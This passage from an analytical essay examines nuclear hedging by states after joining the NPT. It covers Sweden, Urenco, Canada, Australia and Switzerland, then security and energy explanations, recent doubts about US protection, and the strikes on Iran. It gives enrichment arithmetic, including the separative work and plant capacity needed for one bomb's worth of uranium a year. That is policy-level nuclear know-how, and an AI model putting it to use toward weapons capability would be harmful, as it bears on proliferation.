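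In 1971, the year after ratification, FOA acquired 81 grams of uranium enriched to about 92 percent, which it kept until the following year. This uranium contained roughly 4,000 times as much uranium-235 as South Korean scientists produced with lasers in 2000. It has caused no scandal because, unlike the Korean material, it was on the official register, and the institute was using such material in its protection research. Comparing quantities alone would wrongly suggest that Sweden hedged more than South Korea.

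Sweden's expertise lasted longer than its materials. FOA, the defence institute, went on studying the effects of nuclear explosions, the electromagnetic pulse they produce and how plutonium devices behave in storage. Some of its weapons researchers moved into disarmament work. People who can assess another country's bomb know a good deal about building one, so Sweden kept some latent ability through them. But FOA's nuclear work shrank steadily, and no known official paper from after 1970 treats this knowledge as a weapons option.

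This evidence calls for caution because the Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter's study to show the IAEA that weapons work had ended, and included it in Sweden's declaration to the agency. Some files were still secret, and his figures cover FOA's stocks but not those of AB Atomenergi, which held plutonium for its own research. Registers also cannot rule out a hidden experiment, as South Korea's false entries showed. Still, Jonter was willing to contradict an official inquiry on whether FOA had broken its limits, a politically awkward question, and this makes him more credible on what happened afterwards.

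The United States put more pressure on Sweden than the word "voluntary" suggests. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided to try to stop Sweden from acquiring a nuclear weapons capability. The United States also lowered the price of enriched uranium for foreign buyers, which Jonter thinks was probably part of the same policy. Early in 1963 the Swedish scientist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the price was set for political reasons. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb and told Rydberg that the United States would take an extremely negative view of that.

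Sweden belongs at 2 on the scale of pressure for ending its weapons work, one step above its initial grade, because Seaborg had made the American objection plain. Cheap fuel with conditions attached counts as an offer under the definition used here, and no ultimatum to Sweden is known. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) lists American policy as one of several reasons for stopping, along with public opposition, stronger international norms and the conflict between civilian and military aims. These reasons are hard to separate because cheap American uranium helped cause that last conflict.

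### The Dutch share in Urenco

The Netherlands gained the means to make bomb material between signing the NPT in 1968 and ratifying it in 1975. Dutch physicists had worked on centrifuges since the 1950s. Under the Almelo agreement of 4 March 1970, the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany set out to sell enrichment to power companies. The three countries expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and wanted Europe to have a large, commercially competitive enrichment industry.

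The British, Dutch and West German partners each took a third of Urenco, which became an English company in August 1971. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, the West German partner company, Uranit, dates from August 1969 and the Dutch one, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, from that November. The UK Atomic Energy Authority acted for Britain until it set up British Nuclear Fuels in 1971. According to the *Governance* page on Urenco's website, the British and Dutch governments each still own a third, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest.

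The treaty limits what any one owner can do with the technology. Its text, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), requires the supervising committee to approve the sites of major plants and exports of equipment and know-how, so each government has a veto over both. No partner may exploit the centrifuge commercially on its own. Any new research programme with a commercial aim must first be offered to the joint companies, which have four months to take it up.

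In Article VI, the partners promise that nothing from the collaboration will help any non-nuclear state, expressly including the partners themselves, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also promise that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, including Britain's. The agreement came into force on 19 July 1971, so the Netherlands and West Germany had accepted a legal ban on using their centrifuges for weapons nearly four years before they ratified the NPT.

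Leaving the agreement also takes longer than leaving the NPT, which requires only three months' notice. A partner could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for ten years, and then had to wait another year. After a withdrawal, the promises on weapons and inspections remain in force until the governments have arranged for them to continue.

All of these barriers are legal. A Dutch government determined to have a bomb could still have seized the plant at Almelo, which is on Dutch soil. The treaty refers to an initial capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year for the whole partnership, or 350,000 of the units used earlier. That would fuel about three large reactors or, with the cascades rearranged, produce material for about 65 bombs. Joint ownership made the consequences of seizure more serious, as it did for West Germany at Gronau. A diversion would also have been harder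 to hide from partners who understood the machines than from visiting inspectors alone.

The worst proliferation from the Dutch plant came from theft, which joint ownership did not prevent. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme.

No evidence has emerged that a Dutch government wanted its own bomb. We can infer less from this than we could for Taiwan, because American intelligence never watched the Netherlands as closely. But a lack of Dutch interest would not be unusual, since by Lanoszka's count only five of the United States' fourteen NATO allies had even considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 1960 Washington persuaded the Dutch and West German governments to make their centrifuge research secret, but the aim was to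 keep the designs from other countries, and the research continued. The Netherlands therefore stays at 0 for pressure.

### Canada's plutonium and borrowed warheads

Canada started working on plutonium early, and its plutonium was used for other countries' weapons. In April 1944, American, British and Canadian officials meeting in Washington agreed that Canada should build a heavy-water reactor to produce plutonium, according to a timeline from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The laboratory at Chalk River in Ontario extracted plutonium from reactor fuel until 1954. Canada also sold uranium for weapons until 1965.

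Between 1959 and 1964 Canada also sent the United States spent fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. According to *Canada Special Weapons*, a page from the American website GlobalSecurity, the Savannah River plant in South Carolina separated the plutonium and blended it into production for the American weapons programme. Yet the Canadian government had told parliament in December 1945 that it did not intend to make atomic bombs, and there is no sign that it later changed its mind.

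Canadian power stations run on natural uranium and heavy water, so the country did not need an enrichment plant and did not build one. It also never built a commercial reprocessing plant to extract the tonnes of plutonium in its spent fuel. Swedish planners had hoped to use the same type of reactor for a bomb, so the choice of technology reveals little about intent. Canadian reactors mattered more for proliferation abroad, in India and Taiwan, before Canada adopted strict export rules in the mid-1970s.

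Canadian forces had American nuclear warheads, which began to arrive on the last day of 1963 and stayed until 1984, fifteen years after Canada ratified the NPT. The warheads remained American property under American guard, and NATO governments held that this was compatible with the treaty's ban on receiving control over nuclear weapons. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons* calls Canada the first nation to give up its nuclear weapons voluntarily. That overstates what Canada gave up, since it could not have fired the weapons by itself and stayed under American nuclear protection after they left.

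Unlike South Korea, which the United States pressed for nuclear restraint, Canada came under American pressure to accept nuclear warheads. In January 1963 the US State Department publicly contradicted Prime Minister John Diefenbaker, who was putting off accepting warheads for weapons that Canada had already bought. His government fell within days, and Lester Pearson, who won the election that April, took the warheads. The scale measures pressure for restraint, so Canada stays at 0. Its record shows no hedging on any of the three yardsticks, before or after the treaty.

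### Australia's enrichment research

Australia resembles Sweden more than Canada, because officials wanted a weapon and lost interest before ratification. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh, 1997) reconstructed the story from newly opened files. As Broderick (2017) summarises it, the government tried from 1956 to 1963 to obtain nuclear weapons from its allies, under sole Australian control, and from 1964 to 1972 worked towards the ability to make them. Scientists began enrichment research in 1965, at first secretly, in a basement at the Lucas Heights research centre near Sydney. According to *Australia and the atomic empire*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, the research had both civil and military purposes, and Prime Minister John Gorton later admitted a military motive for the power reactor he announced in 1969. His successors dropped the reactor, and Gough Whitlam's Labor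 government ratified the NPT in January 1973.

The enrichment research went on into the 1980s, but by then it was public and had a commercial aim. It gave Australia a little latency after ratification, but it is weak evidence of hedging because the politicians who had wanted the military option were out of office. Broinowski's *Australian nuclear weapons* describes more than three decades of lobbying by politicians, officers and scientists, about twice as long as Walsh's two phases, but lobbying did not necessarily convince governments. American officials wanted Australia to sign, but no threat is known, and the change of government explains the timing better than American pressure does.

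### Switzerland's committee for a broken treaty

Switzerland is the clearest case of a state that hedged after renouncing the bomb without having been threatened. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), the main source, is a history that the Swiss government commissioned, based on its own military files. It describes a government that for decades wanted the option to build nuclear weapons but hardly ever spent money on it.

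In July 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, declared that the army must have the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones. Voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in April 1962, by 537,138 to 286,895, and later rejected a proposal to require a referendum on any purchase. In November 1963 military planners completed a study of how Switzerland could make its own bombs, estimating the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years using enriched uranium, or 2.1 billion over 27 years using plutonium. By May 1964 they had specified fifty bombs for the air force's new Mirage fighters.

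A scandal over the cost of the Mirage fighter inadvertently ended these plans. On 24 April 1964 the Federal Council asked parliament for well over 500 million extra francs for the aircraft. A parliamentary inquiry found that the government had misled members about the cost, and the order was cut from 100 aircraft to 57. Also on 24 April, the chief of the general staff had applied for 20 million francs for uranium prospecting, centrifuges and weapons technology, but the Federal Council granted him only one specialist.

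In 1968 Swiss planners still proposed building 400 warheads over fifteen years, at 100 to 175 million francs a year, but the finance department then refused 1.5 million for centrifuge research. On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the NPT, the defence ministry created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues to keep enough specialist knowledge for Switzerland to count as a threshold state in case the treaty broke down. Its members worried about a West German bomb.

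*Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019), an article on the Swiss National Museum's blog, says that pressure from the superpowers obliged Switzerland to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stussi-Lauterburg's account supports a milder claim. American officials had been uneasy about Swiss plans since 1961 and were alarmed when they learned of the 1963 study, and he thinks the Swiss efforts probably strengthened American interest in a treaty. According to the historian Tudda, the Soviet Union also complained that the Swiss had kept the weapons option open after joining the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Neither account identifies a penalty that Switzerland faced for refusing to sign. The evidence justifies raising Switzerland's grade for joining the treaty from 1 to 2, which is still below the grades of the coerced states.

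The committee continued for more than eleven years after Switzerland ratified the treaty on 9 March 1977. A policy document from that period, edited by a senior staff officer, concluded that Switzerland should take every step the treaty allowed to secure its status as a threshold power and keep it for the long term. In September 1979 the chief of the general staff ordered a regularly updated technical study of how the country could reach that status, and told the committee to propose action in good time if the world situation changed. In the early 1980s committee members considered evaluating a makeshift bomb. Nobody has documented this kind of official interest in South Korea after 1981.

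The Swiss hedge was very limited in practice. The museum's description of a secret weapons programme that continued until 1988 is misleading if it suggests laboratories. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years and spent a total of 67,949 francs from 1970 to 1972, including pay for two physicists. Switzerland had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and the army chief remarked in the early 1970s that he could not clearly see a will to become a threshold power, at least in the government. The committee preserved a set of studies and kept a few people who understood them.

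Switzerland also had uranium it had forgotten about. Members discussed several times how the country might buy natural uranium and store it as a precaution, but nobody mentioned the five and a half tonnes the state already had at a powder factory in Wimmis, which a magazine had reported in 1958. The Federal Council put this uranium under international inspection in August 1981, more than four years after ratification. It was about half the amount of natural uranium that the IAEA treats as significant, and Switzerland could neither enrich it nor separate plutonium from it. On the second yardstick this counts as a lapse, but it looks more like bad record-keeping than concealment.

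Other governments took the studies seriously. In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for some of them by title and author, and the committee's secretary sought permission to exchange part of the material for German work. It is unclear whether the exchange took place. The request is slight evidence that someone in the West German armed forces was also thinking about what to do if the treaty failed.

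By then the committee's members doubted the point of their work. On the last day of 1985, soon after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva, the chairman asked the defence minister to have the Federal Council confirm officially that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. The minister responded with reserve, and the chairman began to consider dissolving the committee. In 1987 a member of parliament asked publicly whether it still existed and why. The committee voted to dissolve itself, with one abstention, and Defence Minister Arnold Koller approved the decision on 1 November 1988. Cerutti, a historian of Swiss nuclear policy, gives the same years for the committee's creation and dissolution.

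## How far threats and doubts about protection explain hedging

A rival explanation is that governments keep the nuclear option open when they face a stronger enemy and doubt their protector, however they entered the NPT. On this view, American threats fell on states that were already in that position. Taiwan, which went furthest in secret after giving way to the United States, had the most dangerous neighbour of the nine states and lost its American treaty. Switzerland hedged although nobody had threatened it, but it also had no ally committed to its defence.

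According to this argument, a state that cannot hold off its enemy alone needs an ally or a weapon that makes up for its weakness. As Gerzhoy argued, an ally's promise always leaves some doubt. Building a bomb would remove the doubt, but it is expensive, breaks the treaty and may drive the ally away. Keeping the ability to build one is cheaper. A government will hedge this way only if it also believes that the ability would shorten the wait for a bomb or make the enemy more careful.

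Put roughly, a government has reason to hedge when

t × a × L > C,

where t is the chance of an attack it could not repel alone, a is the chance that its ally would stay out, L is the loss that a quick route to a bomb would avert, and C is the cost of hedging, including the ally's anger. Because the two chances multiply, doubt about an ally matters little to a state without a serious enemy. Suppose the chance that the ally stays out rises from 20 to 60 percent. For a government that puts the risk of attack at 5 percent, the danger of having to face one alone rises from 1 percent to 3. For a government that puts the risk of attack at 0.1 percent, it rises from 0.02 percent to 0.06, which would not justify much expense.

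Past pressure could still matter, because a government whose ally once threatened to abandon it may see a higher risk of abandonment for years afterwards. Coercion would then be one of several sources of doubt, and the two explanations would overlap. Separating them requires a case where a government lost confidence in its ally for reasons unrelated to earlier threats over nuclear weapons.

The security explanation fits most of the nine cases. South Korea and Taiwan had the most dangerous enemies and the best reasons to doubt American protection, and they did the most hidden nuclear work. Canada and the Netherlands were safer and did none. The two neutrals, Sweden and Switzerland, fit less well. Sweden was closer to Soviet forces, yet it dropped its nuclear option by 1968, while Swiss officers were still discussing theirs in the 1980s. A Swedish commission reported in 1994 that the country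 had secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war, so its government may have expected more protection than its neutrality suggested. That would make Sweden fit the explanation, but it relies on judging the government's doubts after the fact.

### Studies of bombs and studies of plants

Researchers have tested security motives on much larger samples, though mostly to explain weapons programmes, not hedging. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided progress towards a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They analysed data from 1945 to 2000 with hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country will take a step in a given year if it has not already done so. They checked the results with a second method that compares countries at different stages.

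They found that proliferation was strongly associated with the level of economic development, an external threat, the lack of a great power's guarantee and low integration into the world economy. The security explanation predicts the links with threat and the lack of a guarantee. The link with low economic integration is closer to Miller's argument about sanctions, since a country that trades little has less to lose from them.

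*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) analysed starting a weapons programme separately from possessing a weapon. Security concerns helped to explain both. Technological capacity helped to explain which states started programmes, and NPT members were less likely to start one. The study therefore treated latency as one of the causes and the weapons programme as the outcome, the reverse of what a study of hedging needs.

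Their measure of capacity also differs from the counts of plants used earlier. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), a Duke undergraduate thesis, traces it to Stephen Meyer, who in 1984 scored countries on ten indicators, including uranium deposits, chemical engineers, and output of steel and nitric acid. Nobody could count a country's explosives and electronics specialists, so he looked at whether it made or assembled cars, radios or televisions. He concluded that 34 states could have made a bomb in 1982. A later researcher, who assumed that any country could buy uranium, counted 48 for 1992. Jo and Gartzke tightened that assumption and dropped some indicators, but their index still rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001. An index of this kind measures general industry, which grows as technology advances, even in states with no interest in a bomb.

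Contributors to a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which Gartzke and Kroenig introduced, gathered better measures of nuclear security guarantees. In that issue, Bleek and Lorber reported that between 1945 and 2000 states with guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) also concerns weapons rather than plants.

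The finding on guarantees is stronger than it looks, because guarantees go mostly to threatened states and a simple comparison should therefore understate their effect. But protected allies may stay away from the bomb because they feel safe, as the ordinary argument about reassurance holds, or because they fear losing the protection, as Gerzhoy's argument about coercion holds. Both arguments predict the finding, and a variable that records only whether a guarantee exists cannot separate them.

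The estimates also depend on a small number of events. Few governments took each step towards a bomb, and Narang found only 29 that had seriously considered building one. Moving one country's starting date or reclassifying one programme may therefore change the results. More importantly for the nine states, a guarantee that stops a weapons programme may leave a hedge in place. Japan and West Germany had guarantees and built no bomb, but Narang classifies both as having hedged for decades.

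### What drives states towards latency

In *Causes of Nuclear Latency*, Fuhrmann (2024) studied why states acquire latent nuclear capacity. He tested statistically which variables are associated with becoming latent, then examined 22 cases to identify the main motives. Based on his theory of latent deterrence, he predicted that governments want enrichment and reprocessing partly for international influence, even if they never build a bomb. That motive is wider than fear of attack, since influence can be useful to a state that nobody threatens.

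His examples include officials who held this belief. In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč said his country had the industrial and research capacity to meet its armed forces' needs, and warned that it would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. Yugoslavia had a small reprocessing laboratory near Belgrade and belonged to neither alliance, so it fits the security explanation well. Brazil's National Security Council wrote in 1978 that latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. *El País* reported in 1987 that Spanish officials saw their capacity as a powerful deterrent against North African countries. Two former Japanese defence ministers described Japan's capacity in similar terms.

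Such statements are better evidence that officials valued a plant once they had it than that they built it for this purpose. A government that has spent heavily on an industrial project has reason to claim other benefits for it. The evidence is stronger when the claim appears in a secret document, as in Brazil, than when a general makes it as a warning to foreigners.

McKinney modelled whether a country's neighbours affected its likelihood of having an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In many of the models, countries with nuclear-armed neighbours were more likely to have one, and the result was statistically significant. The link with neighbours that had commercial plants fell just short of significance. The thesis is student work and carries less weight than the published studies, but it is one of the few to test security motives against the outcome relevant here.

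The result is also ambiguous, because a nuclear-armed neighbour is not always an enemy. West Germany and Switzerland both bordered nuclear-armed France. The Dutch and West Germans acquired centrifuges by working with each other and with Britain, which had the bomb. Neighbours buy each other's technology and share costs, so latency can spread between friends as well as rivals.

Jeffrey Kaplow's chapter *Latency* (2022) concludes that membership in the non-proliferation regime also increases states' latent capability, because it gives them access to civilian technology. This effect applies to coerced and low-pressure members alike, so a rise in capacity after a state ratifies the treaty is to be expected and is not, on its own, evidence of fear.

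Latency may also lead to more protection. In *Influence Without Arms*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Fuhrmann (2024) reported that American allies eventually hosted more American troops after they acquired enrichment or reprocessing. He takes this to mean that Washington worked harder to reassure an ally as it came closer to a bomb. If so, a researcher who looked only at later years would see a well-protected state with advanced plants, and might conclude that doubts about protection had played no part, when they may have been the reason the state built the plants.

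Allies can exploit this reaction. In a book on nuclear latency as a bargaining tool, Volpe (2023) found that some states had extracted concessions from superpowers by threatening to arm, while many others had tried and failed. He has argued elsewhere that the tactic stops working once a state can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, because others then assume that it will arm whatever they offer. An ally looking for leverage would therefore want a nuclear program that it could advance but that had not reached that point, giving it a reason to hedge even without immediate danger.

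### The loss of confidence in 2025–26

The second Trump administration shook confidence in American protection among states with very different histories. In March 2025 it suspended intelligence sharing and arms deliveries to Ukraine, and the president questioned whether he would defend allies that spent too little on defense. He spoke repeatedly of making Canada an American state. In February 2026 a joint report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, and South Korea's Asan Institute described new questions about how long the American commitment to the alliance would last.

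This is a useful test because the doubt came from Washington's general foreign policy, not from any dispute over an ally's nuclear work. If insecurity drives hedging, all the allies should have moved towards a nuclear weapons option, the most threatened furthest. If earlier coercion drives it, South Korea and Germany should have reacted more strongly than uncoerced allies in a similar position. Japan had faced some pressure to join the NPT, but no known threat.

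| State | Talk | Official position | Concrete steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 76 percent favoured a national bomb in a 2025 Asan poll | President Lee Jae-myung rejects an arsenal | Negotiating with Washington for more freedom to enrich uranium |
| Japan | An official in the prime minister's office said in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons | The government restated its policy of not possessing them | Keeps its large existing fuel programme |
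| Germany | Public debate about a German or European bomb | Friedrich Merz sought talks with France and Britain in 2025 and ruled out a German weapon | Closer nuclear cooperation with France |
| Sweden | Some discussion of a Nordic bomb | Relies on NATO, which it joined in 2024 | Closer nuclear cooperation with France |
| Netherlands | Discussion of a European deterrent | Relies on NATO | Keeps its NATO nuclear role; closer cooperation with France |
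| Canada | A retired chief of the defence staff said in early 2026 that Canada should not rule out a bomb | The defence minister ruled it out | None towards a weapon |

Talk of nuclear weapons increased in all six countries, including Canada, where hardly anyone had raised the subject for decades, but governments' actions were far more modest. In March 2026 President Macron offered European allies a larger part in French nuclear deterrence, and the German, Swedish and Dutch governments responded to doubts about protection by moving closer to another nuclear power. None of the three began acquiring the means to build its own bomb.

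The comparison between Germany and its two European neighbours is the most informative, because all three face the same enemy and can turn to the same alternative protectors. Germany is the only one that Washington may have coerced, yet it behaved much like the other two. This is only weak evidence against a lasting effect of coercion, because the coercion of West Germany is disputed, more than fifty years have passed, and the 1990 treaty on reunification bars Germany from making nuclear weapons.

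South Korea took the most significant step, and it also faces the most immediate threat. North Korea is hostile and nuclear-armed, and no friendly nuclear power nearby could take over the American role. *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (Korea Economic Institute, 2026), by the journalist and scholar Daniel Sneider, describes how the wish for capabilities like Japan's, once held mostly by South Korean conservatives, now spans the political spectrum. The obstacle has been the "123 Agreement", the civil nuclear pact under which the United States controls what South Korea may do with American-supplied fuel and technology. The Lee government wants it changed, particularly so that South Korea can enrich uranium for nuclear-powered submarines.

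That request is consistent with hedging but does not prove it. A country with a large reactor industry also has commercial reasons to enrich uranium, and nuclear submarines need fuel. South Korea was also the only one of the six states that had both been coerced and faced an acute threat, so its behaviour fits either explanation.

South Korean polls on nuclear weapons are a poor guide to policy. Respondents face no consequences for saying yes, and pollsters usually don't mention the risk of sanctions, the loss of reactor fuel or a break with Washington. Support for a bomb has been high for more than a decade, but no government of either party has started to build one. Japanese polls have long shown majorities against nuclear weapons, although Japan could build them much sooner than South Korea.

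Sneider's article should be read with some care, because the institute is registered in the United States as an agent of a South Korean public research corporation, though he writes in his own name. The article also describes Japan's 45 tonnes of plutonium, eight of them held in Japan, as weapons-grade. The plutonium came from power reactors and is of a lower grade, but by the IAEA's measure the eight tonnes in Japan would still be enough for about a thousand bombs.

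The article also cites Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who estimated that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year and a plutonium weapon in up to two years. He thought South Korea would need more than two years just to produce the fissile material. By these estimates, Japan just meets or narrowly misses Levite and Dalton's three-to-six-month threshold, and South Korea falls well short of it.

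Washington's attitude may have changed the disadvantages of hedging as well as the need for it. Sneider writes that President Trump has at times signalled that he would not oppose allied arsenals. Hecker observed that without American retaliation many of the disadvantages for South Korea and Japan would disappear. In the inequality above, the same administration would have raised a and lowered C. Dalton (2026) examines friendly proliferation, the idea that the United States should accept its friends having nuclear weapons, and argues that its advocates rarely consider what would follow, including for the alliances in Europe and Asia.

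### Does latency deter an attack or invite one?

The security explanation assumes that governments expect a nuclear option to make them safer. In his lecture, Fuhrmann supported that belief with statistics, using an updated list of 33 latent states. According to Lodgaard's review of Fuhrmann's book, 13 of them never made more than laboratory quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten armed themselves.

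Fuhrmann studied pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010, using their votes at the United Nations to measure how far their foreign policies agreed. He measured how this agreement changed when one of the pair acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He then compared that change with the change between similar rivals over the same years, to avoid mistaking a general thaw in relations for an effect of the plant.

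When the latent state's programme seemed restrained, meaning that it was not racing for a bomb, agreement between the rivals rose by 8 to 12 percent for at least the first six years. When the state seemed to be racing, agreement fell by 10 to 32 percent. Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024) extends the method to fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. In his lecture he reported that restrained latent states experienced fewer crices, while unrestrained ones ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

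Fuhrmann coded each programme by what the state was actually doing, though an enemy responds to what it believes the state is doing. He acknowledged this problem, noting that even Israeli officials disagreed with one another about Iran's intentions, and therefore gave more weight to his case studies than to the statistics. Similar votes at the United Nations are also a minor benefit compared with avoiding invasion, which is what a threatened government hopes to get from a hedge.

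Fuhrmann argues in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that an unarmed nuclear programme is a weak deterrent. Retaliation would come late, if at all, and an attacker may expect to win first. Building or using a bomb would also hurt the state that threatens it, which makes the threat hard to believe. Worst of all, the programme may tempt an enemy to strike before it is complete. He argues that working enrichment or reprocessing plants, vital interests at stake and visible restraint can reduce these problems but not remove them.

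He also gives reasons to expect that an advanced programme would be hard to destroy. It has many sites, some of which outsiders may not know about. A state can move its centrifuges, as Libya did in 2002 because it feared a strike, or build plants underground, as Iran did at Fordow, 300 feet below a mountain. Bombing an operating plant may spread radioactive material, and it does not destroy the scientists' knowledge. By contrast, when Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, each programme depended on a single site that was not yet running.

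Iran met nearly all of these conditions, but Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, including the working enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They went to war with it again in 2026. After the first attacks, the IAEA reported no increase in radiation outside the sites. Fear of contamination, which Fuhrmann thought was strongest for reactors, evidently did little to protect enrichment plants.

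Sneider argues that the war showed latency had failed as a strategy. He cites Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, who described Iran's posture as the worst possible one because Iran was close enough to a bomb to justify a preventive attack but lacked the bomb that might have stopped it. South Korea and Japan might make the same mistake, with capabilities that alarm their neighbours but cannot deter them. If either began to arm, it would face a dangerous period before it had a usable weapon, and a much longer one if it wanted submarine-launched missiles that could survive an attack.

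Defenders of latency can reply that Iran was not showing restraint. It had enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above what its power reactor needed, and had restricted inspectors. Fuhrmann's theory predicts instability for a state that others believe is racing for a bomb, so Iran would fit the theory. The campaign also left doubts about whether force had solved the problem, because inspectors could not verify afterwards where all of the 60 percent enriched uranium was. Before June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

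The case of Iran shows a weakness in this defence. If analysts judge a programme unrestrained because it was attacked, the theory can never be wrong. They would have to judge restraint before any attack, by signs such as enrichment level, inspections and weapons design. Iran did poorly on the first two before 2025, which helps Fuhrmann's case, although many observers at the time still thought Tehran was hedging and had not decided to build a bomb. Hedging is of limited use if it protects a state only when its enemies are convinced that it is harmless.

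One war also cannot show how often latency deters an attack. Iran's enemies had considered attacking for about two decades before they did so on this scale, and its capabilities may have contributed to the delay. Iran does not closely resemble the states in this comparison, because it had no nuclear-armed ally. China or Russia would have to consider an American response before bombing a Japanese plant. Panda thinks they might begin with cyberattacks and other measures short of war, and might avoid force as long as a limited American nuclear guarantee remained.

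Fuhrmann conceded in 2024 that latency would probably not be enough against a quick invasion that could topple a government. He thought a state would have to be within days of a bomb for that, and neither Japan nor South Korea is that close on Hecker's estimates. A government that fears a sudden attack may conclude from Iran that a hedge is useless, and either give it up or build a weapon. Iran's experience is much less relevant to a slow deterioration in relations, or to bargaining with an ally, where months of warning might be enough.

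### Danger does not explain secrecy

Threats and doubts about protection can help explain which governments want a nuclear option, but not why some advertise it and others conceal it. A hidden capability cannot deter anyone, so a state that hedges to deter an enemy should want the enemy to know, and Fuhrmann finds that hedgers usually do. Kukoč issued his warning in public. An official in Japan's defence ministry said he thought the process of building nuclear weapons would begin if a North Korean missile struck Japanese soil.

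Taiwan built its hot cell in secret in the 1980s, so the plant could not deter Beijing or persuade Washington to offer more protection. It could only give Taiwan a head start on an actual weapon. South Korea's hidden experiments were too small even for that. Both governments faced dangers at least as great as Japan's but had much less freedom to show what they were doing.

The obvious difference is what Washington tolerated. It allowed Japan to enrich and reprocess under inspection and accepted West Germany's share in Urenco, but it blocked South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant and forced Taiwan to close its laboratories. A government whose ally will punish it for an open plant must either give up the option or hide it, however great the threat it faces. Secrecy therefore reflects the ally's policy as well as the hedger's fears.

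American policy does not explain every case either. The Swiss committee worked in secret although Switzerland had no ally to offend, and the committee could have had little effect on any enemy. By the 1980s, publicly announcing that the army wanted threshold status would have caused trouble at home and embarrassed a government that had ratified the treaty. Domestic politics and a state's reputation for keeping its promises also influence how openly it can hedge.

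South Korea's negotiations over enrichment are partly an attempt to escape this choice. If Washington agrees, South Korea could openly hold a capability that the United States spent decades denying it, with inspectors monitoring the plant. It would then look much more like Japan, and outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether the plant was for fuel, submarines or a bomb.

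## How far energy economics explains enrichment and reprocessing

A country with many reactors and little uranium has civilian reasons to want enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can also make material for bombs. Its own enrichment plant protects it from a supplier who raises prices or stops deliveries. A reprocessing plant recovers plutonium that reactors can use as fuel, and it frees space in storage pools that are filling up. If these reasons explain why countries build the plants, a country's reactors and its shortage of uranium should predict whether it has them, and past American threats or a dangerous neighbour should add little to the prediction.

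A government with energy motives can also be expected to build a plant large enough to serve its reactors, compare the cost with the price of the same service abroad, and drop the project if buying is cheaper. Energy motives do not explain a plant that is far too small to fuel a power station, or one that a government keeps regardless of cost.

### Work for a reactor and work for a bomb

Separative work units measure the effort needed to enrich uranium, whether for reactor fuel or weapons. According to *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, a 1,300-megawatt power station needs about 25 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.75 percent each year, which takes about 120,000 units to produce. At that rate, a one-gigawatt reactor would need about 92,000 units a year. This is less than the 105,000 units calculated earlier for 20 tonnes of fuel at 4 percent because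 the fuel is less enriched.

One bomb requires about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, according to *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications* (2024) from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. Producing that much takes the 5,400 separative work units calculated earlier. A plant that fuels a one-gigawatt reactor could therefore instead produce enough for about 17 bombs a year, or one every three weeks.

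Since 2012, the operator of Japan's Rokkasho enrichment plant has installed newer machines with a capacity of about 75,000 separative work units a year, out of a planned 1.5 million, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

| Capacity in units a year | Reactors of one gigawatt it could fuel | Bombs' worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 0.06 | 1 |
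| 75,000 (Rokkasho's newer machines) | 0.8 | 14 |
| 92,000 | 1 | 17 |
| 1,500,000 (Rokkasho as planned) | 16 | about 280 |

An enrichment plant with a capacity of 5,400 units a year would not be commercially viable. At $100 a unit, the round price in Citizendium's example, it would sell $540,000 worth of enrichment a year, barely enough to cover security. Prices have since risen well above that, but the plant would lose money even at $300 a unit. That loss would be trivial to a government that wants one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

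Small size alone does not prove a military purpose, since any company that wants a large plant has to test its machines in a small one. The Dutch and the West Germans did this before Urenco built commercial plants. Better evidence of a small plant's purpose is whether it leads to a larger one or whether its owner has customers waiting.

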